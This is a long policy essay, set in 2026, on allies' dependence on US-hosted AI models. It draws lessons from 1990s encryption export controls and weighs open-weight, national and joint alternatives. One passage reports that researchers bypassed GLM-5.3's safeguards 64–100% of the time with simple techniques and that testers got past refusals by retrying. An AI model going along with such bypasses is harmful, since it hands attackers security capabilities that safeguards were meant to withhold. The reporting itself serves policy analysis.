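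Arms contracts protect buyers less than they appear to. A Foreign Military Sale agreement sets out prices, deliveries and each side's duties, but its standard terms let the US suspend or cancel the sale in unusual circumstances, and Turkey lost aircraft that it had paid for. Contracts also do not guarantee openness. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) found that the Pentagon had blocked publication of an annual report on the programme for the first time in two decades, and that Britain, a main partner, had not seen it. Still, a buyer in a Foreign Military Sale has an agreement with the US government and can complain to it directly. A European bank that uses a restricted model has a contract only with the laboratory or a cloud company, and neither can promise that the US government will not interfere with the service.

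Long delivery times help both the supplier and the buyer. Years often pass between an order and the last delivery, so the supplier can keep asking for things while the buyer waits. The buyer also has time to object, arrange an alternative or refuse before it depends on the weapon, and it keeps whatever has already arrived. By contrast, an ally can start using a hosted model within days and reorganise its work around it within months, long before it learns what the supplier might later ask for.

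## What does the history of encryption export controls show?

Until the end of 1996, the US munitions list covered commercial encryption software as well as missiles and fighter aircraft. Companies needed a licence to sell this software abroad, even to allies. In the mid-1990s the US government offered to relax the rule for companies that built in a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages, and it sent an envoy to persuade allied governments to adopt the same design. Most of those governments declined, and by the summer of 2000 the US had dropped most of the controls.

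### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. After the Second World War, almost all the customers were armed forces and governments, so the State Department put all encryption on the munitions list, whatever its strength or purpose. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this control became a problem once businesses wanted encryption too. Each sale needed its own licence naming the final customer, but a company selling through shops rarely knows who that is. Approval could take months, and officials could refuse a sale without considering whether the buyer would get an equivalent product elsewhere.

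The State Department relied on advice about encryption exports from the NSA, whose work depended on reading foreign messages. When academics began publishing research on encryption in the 1970s, the NSA hoped for legal power over what they could publish. It got only a scheme for submitting papers voluntarily, but it still had the export rules. The export rules also weakened encryption inside the US. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and many sold the weaker, exportable version of a product everywhere to avoid the expense of making two.

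### What key length means

A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If the encryption method is sound, an attacker can do no better than try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many.

In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to break a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine tested roughly 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows how long a machine of that speed would take to try every key.

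| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Even 40-bit encryption was a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot filter a message by its content before decrypting it.

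### Published code and the courts

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily convert back into a file, and the government had not objected.

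The State Department refused the engineer Phil Karn a licence to export a disk of the encryption code printed in a well-known textbook, although shops had already sold more than 1,500 copies of the book overseas. A judge in Washington dismissed Karn's challenge in March 1996, calling the matter a political question.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in court. He had written a short program that turned a type of code anyone could export into an encryption program, which needed a licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech, and she later struck down the rules as an unconstitutional restraint on publication. A federal appeals court agreed with her in May 1999. It then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, which never took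 place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online and teach them to classes that included foreigners. He lost in the trial court in 1998, but in April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. The Supreme Court never decided whether the controls were constitutional.

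### From the Clipper chip to key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had a court order. Few people bought the product. By 1996 officials preferred the term "key recovery", and companies or other private organisations could hold the keys instead.

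On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for up to two years if they committed to developing key recovery. They had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. Products that already had key recovery could go abroad with keys of any length.

Six weeks later President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) he cited encryption's growing legitimate use and the market's importance to the US economy. But he applied the controls to every destination, allies included, and treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the poster took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. An executive order issued the same day let the Commerce Secretary keep controls on a product even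 if foreigners could buy something similar elsewhere.

Within seven months, 33 companies had submitted plans for key recovery, and officials had approved 29 of the plans. More than fifty companies eventually joined an industry alliance to develop the technology, though Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that every member was sincere. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA was a founding member, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

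### Lotus Notes and the Swedish parliament

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary that made the email and office program Notes, had already reached its own deal. From January 1996 it could export Notes with 64-bit keys if it encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could recover them. To read a message, the NSA had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64, which meant nearly 17 million times as many possible keys.

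Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) treated Lotus's deal as a break with the companies lobbying together against the controls. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said Lotus had been "desperate enough" to seek a short-term solution, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). The deal illustrates why a government may prefer to pressure companies one at a time.

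Swedish officials learned from a newspaper that US authorities had keys to Lotus Notes. Laurin and Froste (1997) reported in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A* that Notes users included all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and defence department staff. The defence department's head of data security said he had not known about the keys. Parliament's director said parliament handled sensitive information about Sweden's interests and should not leave the keys with the US government or anyone else. Lotus could not tell the reporters which American authorities had the keys or what rules governed their use.

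Kaufman (1999), who had worked on the arrangement, objected in a mailing-list post, *more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, that none of this was secret. Lotus had announced it in a press release in January 1996. He added that the export version was as secure against the US government as any legal export, and more secure against everyone else. He was right on both points, but the Swedes had still bought the program without understanding what the NSA could do with it. About sixty Swedish companies answered a survey by their employers' federation and firmly opposed leaving keys in the US.

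### Crypto AG

Buying from a neutral country was not necessarily safer. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments over several decades. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed this in February 2020, using an internal CIA history.

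The customers included Iran, India and Pakistan, but also the NATO allies Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. West German officials were uncomfortable with spying on so many friends. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA carried on until 2018. An ally that chose Swiss machines to avoid depending on the United States could have ended up more exposed than Swedish users of Lotus Notes, because Lotus had at least published its arrangement.

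### David Aaron's mission

In November 1996 Clinton made David Aaron, the US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), his special envoy for cryptography. According to the State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), Aaron's instructions were to win acceptance of the principle that governments need timely access to encrypted material, including across borders, and to start planning an international system of key recovery. He was also to keep in mind the American interest in a strong position for US companies in foreign markets.

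The notes for his London meeting, in the US government's *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*, are franker. The US government wanted key recovery to dominate the commercial market. It could not make key recovery compulsory at home, so it would use export relief to create the market. Allies could have their own key holders if both governments approved them, and Washington expected to hand over decrypted messages when an ally made a legitimate request and the keys were in the US. American officials were asking allies to commit to a system that Congress had not adopted.

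The reception was mixed. EPIC's *U.S. crypto czar's travel records revealed* (1998), based on documents the privacy group obtained after a year of litigation, shows that Aaron also lobbied in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. The Japanese government asked to keep the meetings secret.

In January 1997 Aaron told a security conference in San Francisco that allies supported key recovery, according to *U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation* (1997). Two months later the OECD's 29 members declined to endorse it, agreeing only that national policies "may allow lawful access" to encrypted data or keys. According to *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet* (Markoff, 1997), Britain and France had backed the American proposal, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland had policies that protected privacy. Germany's interior ministry wanted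 some restrictions, but its justice and economics ministries opposed them. Britain's new Labour government then became less supportive of the proposal, and in October 1997 the European Commission rejected it, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

In 1998 Washington began to let allied users have strong encryption without key recovery. In July it offered this to financial institutions in 45 countries whose money-laundering laws it considered acceptable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In September it extended the offer to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants in Western Europe, Japan and Australia. It also lifted restrictions on exporting 56-bit products to all but seven countries, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key.

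German officials still accused the US of trying to dominate the market and of giving its intelligence services a back door. Aaron answered them in Bonn that October, in a speech reproduced in USIS's *Aaron Says Encryption Protects Privacy, Commerce* (1998). He said the export rules let foreign companies hold their own keys, and that the US government did not require anyone to keep keys in the US for its use. This fairly described the rules on key recovery. But he did not mention Lotus Notes, whose export version gave the NSA part of every key, so the Germans had some reason to remain suspicious.

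### The Wassenaar compromise

In December 1998 the two sides met again in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The members agreed to stop controlling encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits. They also exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but placed those with longer keys under the group's controls for the first time.

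Both sides claimed victory. USIS's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998) quotes Aaron saying that the agreement would help level the playing field for exporters, since foreign rivals would now face similar limits. Kuner's *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998) translates a press release in which the German economics ministry stressed that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key recovery. The US had secured a common limit on strong products, but not the access to messages that it had originally sought.

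The limit was also fragile. It would lapse after two years unless members renewed it, it left the rules on freely available software unchanged, and each country decided how to apply it. In April 1999, a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting satellite and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that the US was spying on their companies. Diffie and Landau think this ended European cooperation, because governments that had disagreed about encryption now all wanted protection from American eavesdropping.

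Gore announced on September 16, 1999, that the US would loosen its encryption export controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on January 14, let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad after a single technical review, but many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. In June the EU decided to end its controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners. In July the US removed the licence requirement for exports to the EU and several other allies, including their governments.

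### Why did the policy collapse?

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved, including officials, company executives and campaigners. Most blamed the failure of key escrow mainly on the industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could get the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, said the industry was the biggest factor. He called PGP "background noise" and said that policy papers for the president never treated the court cases as relevant. Richard George of the NSA thought the court rulings were the main cause.

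The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and most of the people approached did not take part. They also concern key escrow, which had lost most of its support by late 1997, while the export controls lasted until 2000. Congress and the courts probably mattered more to the export controls. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees that had to consider it, and the appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May. The administration changed the regulations itself in September, avoiding a law that would have been harder to reverse.

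The industry's best argument against the controls was the availability of foreign substitutes, although their importance is hard to measure. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. A 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA did not find strong foreign products widely available. Product counts are weak evidence of sales, but some substitutes were clearly practical. Markoff described Brokat, a small German company that sold Deutsche Bank and others a package that added strong encryption to American web browsers.

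The allies' refusal made these substitutes much more important. If Germany and Japan had required key recovery in their own markets, American companies would have lost little by including it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that companies might have made the system acceptable by keeping each country's keys in that country, but nobody looked closely at the industry's claims. Once the OECD and the Commission had declined to support key recovery, companies could argue that it would lose them foreign customers, and officials had no good reply.

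Open publication mattered less in the 1990s than PGP's fame suggests. PGP was too difficult for most people to use, and Baker said the NSA was much more worried about products from large companies, since it expected small developers to make mistakes that the agency could exploit. Publication did undermine the controls on operating systems, because foreigners who had the source code could add encryption to a system that an American programmer had released without it.

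### Did the controls buy useful years?

The best argument for the controls is that they were never meant to be permanent. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, accept that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It also kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products during the 1990s, when internet use was growing quickly. Baker goes further, arguing that criminals and terrorists now misuse strong encryption as the NSA predicted.

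The amount of intelligence gained from this delay is secret, so nobody outside government can properly weigh it against the drawbacks. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported the Clipper chip, later said the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. The NSA also had other ways around encryption after the controls ended. The documents that Snowden leaked describe a long covert effort to break internet encryption and insert weaknesses into commercial products.

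Export controls also created security risks that appeared much later, and these affected Americans as well as the foreigners for whom the weakened encryption was intended. Web servers and browsers kept the weakened "export" modes from the 1990s long after anyone needed them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack in which someone positioned between a user and a website could force the connection into one of these modes. The attacker could then break the website's 512-bit key, which is short for that type of encryption, in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's. In May another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack that affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

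### How far does the analogy with AI models hold?

The encryption controls gave the US little leverage, judged by the five conditions set out earlier. Allies could buy or write substitutes, and the US couldn't switch off a program after letting a company sell it. American companies bore much of the cost and complained to Congress. The companies knew that key recovery would earn them export relief, but the US made no equally clear demand of allied governments. Aaron had to tell them that the US had no preconceived solution, so he could not give them a list of steps that would guarantee their citizens access to American products.

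Open-weight models resemble PGP in that nobody can recall copies once they are published. If the US government tried to stop an American laboratory from publishing weights, it might face a lawsuit like Bernstein's. The laboratory's argument would probably be weaker than his, since the courts protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read a file of weights in that way. Clinton's argument that encryption code was a working product, and not just information, fits weights better than it fitted the code.

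Cody uses the 1990s to argue that the June 2026 directive was bound to fail. He says officials moved encryption to the Commerce Department once they realised they could not contain published mathematics. But Clinton kept the controls when he transferred encryption to Commerce, and he explicitly extended them to code posted online. Anthropic also had not published either model the directive covered, so it could still withdraw them, which no seller of encryption software could have done in 1996.

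Hosting also makes it harder to find a substitute. A German bank could keep its American browser and add Brokat's encryption, but adding a missing capability to a weaker AI model is much harder, so a bank today has to find another model that is good enough.

The Swedish complaint about Notes applies more strongly to hosted models. To read a message from the Swedish parliament, the NSA would have had to intercept it and then search a trillion keys, whereas the supplier of a hosted model receives the text in readable form. Allies refused in 1997 to build access to private messages into their communications, but many of their ministries and companies now voluntarily send private text to American companies.

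Product-based controls on cyber capabilities also cannot easily separate attackers from defenders, a problem that hosting does not remove. In 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control intrusion software. Cody recounts that the definitions also covered tools that security testers use legitimately, and that the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and companies objected. In September 1998 the US had partly avoided this difficulty by exempting types of customer in named countries, whatever the strength of the encryption, so a bank in Frankfurt could look up whether it qualified.

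## What can allies do to reduce their dependence?

Allied leaders mostly responded to the June 2026 cut-off by asking for more access to American models. At the Evian summit, Ursula von der Leyen supported her request by saying the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted close coordination with Washington but said Europe had to catch up. President Macron was blunter, calling the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026). He also promised more money for French AI companies in case international cooperation broke down.

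An ally that wants to rely less on American suppliers can run open-weight models, fund a national developer, build a model jointly with other countries, or threaten to withhold something the United States needs. It can also decide that depending on America is still the better option.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

No supplier can switch off an open-weight model that an ally runs itself, but the best closed models are better than open-weight ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a time lag.

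*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on one general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

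The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. This partly explains why the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. On its index, which combines many security tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so the best open model was six to seven months behind in October. The lag would have been about two months shorter in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Some of the scores also come from only a few tests.

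Britain's AISI runs its own tests, including the simulated corporate network described earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, the June predecessor of GLM-5.3, four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated network. The institute trusts the four-month figure more because it comes from many more tasks.

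| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability on one index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Its own cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend heavily on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Kimi outscored every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on another index from the company whose index Raschka used. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?* finds that across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to what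 a user would experience. Both figures exclude unreleased models.

### What a lag means for a defender

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. During it, defenders with the strongest closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers can download similar models. An ally without access loses that head start. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September, a few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored only five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mythos 5 is stronger than the Preview, so ENISA still gained something, but it had missed most of the period in which the first Glasswing members could work ahead of everyone else.

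Once the lag is over, attackers and defenders have the same tool. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that the maker of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each in computing. Defenders who rely on open models therefore have to install fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

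Open models have an advantage for an ally that Washington or a laboratory has not approved for restricted access, because they are less likely to refuse security work. The public versions of the strongest closed models refuse most advanced security work, as the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, whereas AISI met few refusals from open models and got round those by trying again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience points the same way. The weak safeguards worry them, but also make the model more useful to a hospital's security team than a more capable model that refuses to help.

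Tom Uren went further in Lawfare on June 26, arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. That was premature, since in July CAISI, the American testing institute, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. By late August his case was much stronger.

Substitution is cheap compared with the other responses. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' list prices. An ally that wants full control also needs its own chips. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. A government that already has these chips could set up the model in weeks, but most hospitals would need someone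 else to host it.

### The best open models are Chinese

Many allied governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model inside a ministry. CAISI found that an earlier Kimi model's answers in Chinese were highly censored. The Center for a New American Security argues that wide use of Chinese systems creates dependencies that give Beijing leverage and spread security weaknesses, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS (2026)). An ally can reduce some of these risks by running the model on machines with no outside connection. It cannot fully rule out hidden behaviour, because nobody can yet tell with certainty from a model's weights what it will do.

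Beijing may also limit future releases. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that these cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through the developer's own servers. The American order of June 2026 also covered such access. If Beijing enforced the controls strictly, foreign users would have to move from copies they control to services that a Chinese company could switch off.

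Enforcement may not be strict. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, days after the proposal, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "controllability", and concludes that the government has not settled how to balance the two.

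Washington might object too. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) described the US government in August as weighing restrictions on Chinese models, and the American AI Exports Program already excludes them from its packages. An ally can avoid the problem by choosing Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon published on December 1. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, so avoiding Chinese models adds about three months of lag.

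### National programmes

Sovereign AI means capability that a state can keep using without another state's permission. It is hard to tell which sovereign AI programmes are reactions to the June cut-off. Canada's national AI strategy, worth $2.3 billion (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*), came out on June 4, eight days before the cut-off. The European Commission had presented its own technology sovereignty plan on June 3 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*). Both were already worried about dependence before Lutnick gave them a new reason to be.

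Canada has since gone further, promising on October 29 to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "true sovereignty depends on our ability to build, adopt, and govern AI". According to the Canadian prime minister's office, in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure there by 2030, and the government will pay in stages.

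A week later the federal budget promised to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of computing capacity. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres, according to Scott (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. The government plans to guarantee start-ups' purchases of computing capacity instead of building the centres itself. Developers need large, reliable customers before banks will lend to them, so they prefer large foreign companies to Canadian start-ups. A guarantee would make the start-ups safer customers. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's earlier computing strategy, thought the target reasonable but said it might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

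In late November Ottawa also added C$700 million to a fund that pays part of companies' cloud bills. Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, reports that the fund covers up to 80% of the cost when the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% for other eligible providers in Canada. The expansion is part of the June strategy, so ministers may have planned it before the cut-off.

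These are large sums for Canada but small next to the cost of a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. Canada's stake in Cohere, a little over US$1 billion, would therefore pay for about one leading run in 2026 or less than half of one in 2027. A laboratory may make several such runs a year, and it must also pay its researchers. The projections extend past trends and are uncertain, but other estimates are mostly higher. Dario Amodei, for example, had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

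Other allies had also started before June 2026:

- **France** announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI infrastructure in February 2025. Its leading developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion that September, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.
- **Germany** has JUPITER, a public supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips, though scientists share it for many purposes.
- **The EU** set aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027.
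- **Japan** planned about ¥1 trillion (some $6 billion) over five years for a domestic model, according to Japanese press reports in December 2025.
- **South Korea** chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. One was led by SK Telecom, which lost its access to Mythos the following June.
- **India** approved a mission worth about $1.25 billion in 2024 and picked the start-up Sarvam to build a national model.

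None of these programmes could fund a continuing race with Anthropic or OpenAI. They could still give a country its own language data and engineers who know how to train, adapt and host models. Those engineers would let it make better use of foreign open weights. Britain's nuclear programme is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since its own work on the bomb was a condition for regaining access to American nuclear secrets in 1958.

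National programmes take years and leave allies dependent on American chip designers. Nvidia is investing in Cohere alongside the Canadian government, and the new data centres will mostly use American-designed chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. Washington could bargain over licences for American-designed chips, as it did with the Gulf states, though not over chips that had already arrived.

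### A joint programme

At Evian, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, urged the G7 to produce the most capable AI and "also the second most capable AI", a place China now holds. In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already drawn up a plan for "bridge powers" to build frontier models together. Bridge powers are countries with real AI talent and computing power but too little to keep up alone.

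Their economic argument for joint training is about fixed costs. The cost of using a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same however many people use the model. If ten countries train one model together, each can pay a tenth of that cost instead of paying in full for much the same model. They compare joint training with three alternatives. Imported closed models perform well, but the supplier can withdraw them. Open models are cheap but less capable, and models from national champions are both expensive and less capable.

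They think the partners could find the inputs. Most training data is already public. They hope that some of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers would "call home", since 87 of them come from or work in countries other than the US and China. They also point to the EU's planned computing centres and suggest betting on new methods, because the partners could not match American spending.

The researcher count is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes people who left Europe or India for Californian laboratories long ago, and the paper doesn't estimate how many would return. The funding is also limited. The €20 billion of European commitments would buy roughly one leading cluster at the paper's projected 2028 price, with little left for repeated training runs.

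The paper also predicted that open models would fall further behind, because governments would stop developers from publishing dangerous ones. So far the evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite its hacking ability. But Beijing has proposed its new controls, and Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If open models stay within a few months of the frontier, the partners would be paying billions for a small improvement on something free. If governments stop the releases, the joint programme becomes much more valuable, but it would by then be years late.

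The plan also depends on American chips, according to its own notes. It would need fast decisions from governments with different interests, because AI models become obsolete in months. The precedents it cites include CERN and Airbus, but also ITER, the international fusion reactor, whose members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034.

Members of the partnership could still lose access to the model. The plan calls for a few core facilities, and a country that hosted them could cut off the others much as Washington can now. Each member could prevent this by keeping its own copy of the weights, but every copy would be another target for thieves. The plan does not specify whether members would license the model or use it through a central body. The authors argue that partners with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model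 from everyone. This is plausible for a general ban, but it would not stop the other members from cutting off one unpopular member.

### What allies could withhold

The American AI industry depends on allies at several points. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best processors, including Nvidia's. Abecassis and colleagues say that a joint frontier model would also give its owners leverage in negotiations.

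None of the reported remarks from Evian linked these goods to model access. Macron's warning about lost customers came closest to a threat, but he offered it as a reason for Washington to share.

South Korea had the best opportunity to use chip supplies as leverage, because SK Hynix belongs to the same group as SK Telecom and Nvidia could not easily replace its memory. But published accounts of how SK Telecom lost access to Mythos describe no Korean threat over memory. A threat would have carried clear risks, since SK Hynix earns much of its profit from selling memory to Nvidia and South Korea relies on American troops. Taiwan is in an even weaker position because it needs American weapons to deter China. Washington has been able to influence where ASML sells its machines, partly because they contain important American parts. An embargo on the machines would also hurt TSMC and Samsung before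 it affected any laboratory in California.

Two disputes from 2025 show how such threats can fail or succeed. In March the premier of Ontario, Doug Ford, put a 25% surcharge on electricity exports to three American states in response to tariffs. Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ford suspended the surcharge the next day. China did better in October, when it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the US suspended a rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls in return. China could bear a long dispute and supplied something the US could not quickly buy elsewhere. An ally that also relies on American military protection would find it harder to hold out.

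Europe's strongest leverage may be access to its market, because AI companies want European customers. Since December 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to restrict a foreign country's services, investment and access to public contracts in response to economic pressure. Macron called for its use in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump backed down before the EU acted. The instrument is poorly suited to AI, because if the EU blocked American models in response to losing access to one, European companies would lose the others too.

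Britain's testing expertise is different because it directly benefits the American laboratories. It still did not protect Britain from the June cut-off. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* relays reports that the UK's institute lost access along with other Five Eyes partners. Expertise may work better as a reason to restore access, or to grant it early, than as something to threaten to withhold, because refusing to test models would also leave Britain knowing less about them.

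### The case for staying dependent

Many companies and some governments may reasonably decide to change very little. The public in allied countries lost one model for just under three weeks, while other strong models stayed available. As the invented example earlier showed, a cut-off of that length would not by itself justify even a modest standing investment. Duplicating a frontier laboratory would cost billions a year and probably produce something worse, and complete self-sufficiency would give up the gains from sharing that Clayton and colleagues describe. Some European competitors did not blame Washington for the cut-off. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian developer Domyn, said that the administration had been "pushed and forced" to act by the way Anthropic had advertised its models' hacking ability.

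Safety is another argument for relying on hosted models, because the laboratory that hosts a model can still ban users or repair safeguards. Several new national laboratories working in a hurry, with weaker security than Anthropic's, would give thieves more places to steal models from.

These arguments are strongest for ordinary work, such as drafting and programming, where users can easily switch to another model. They are weaker for a national cyber agency, which may need the model most just when Washington reserves it for American use. They also assume that the supplier stays friendly. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that a cut-off could leave Europe or Canada "extremely vulnerable". Abecassis and colleagues also worry that an ally that avoids American models to stay independent may fall behind economically and militarily, and end up weaker than if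 it had accepted the dependence.

An ally can keep buying American models and still prepare in case it loses access to them. A ministry can write its software to work with more than one model, keep an open-weight model running on domestic machines, and practise switching to it before an emergency. This would probably cost far less than a national laboratory, and the ministry could finish within months. The fallback model would be roughly three to seven months behind the frontier, which is good enough for most office work but would leave a cyber agency without the newest tools.

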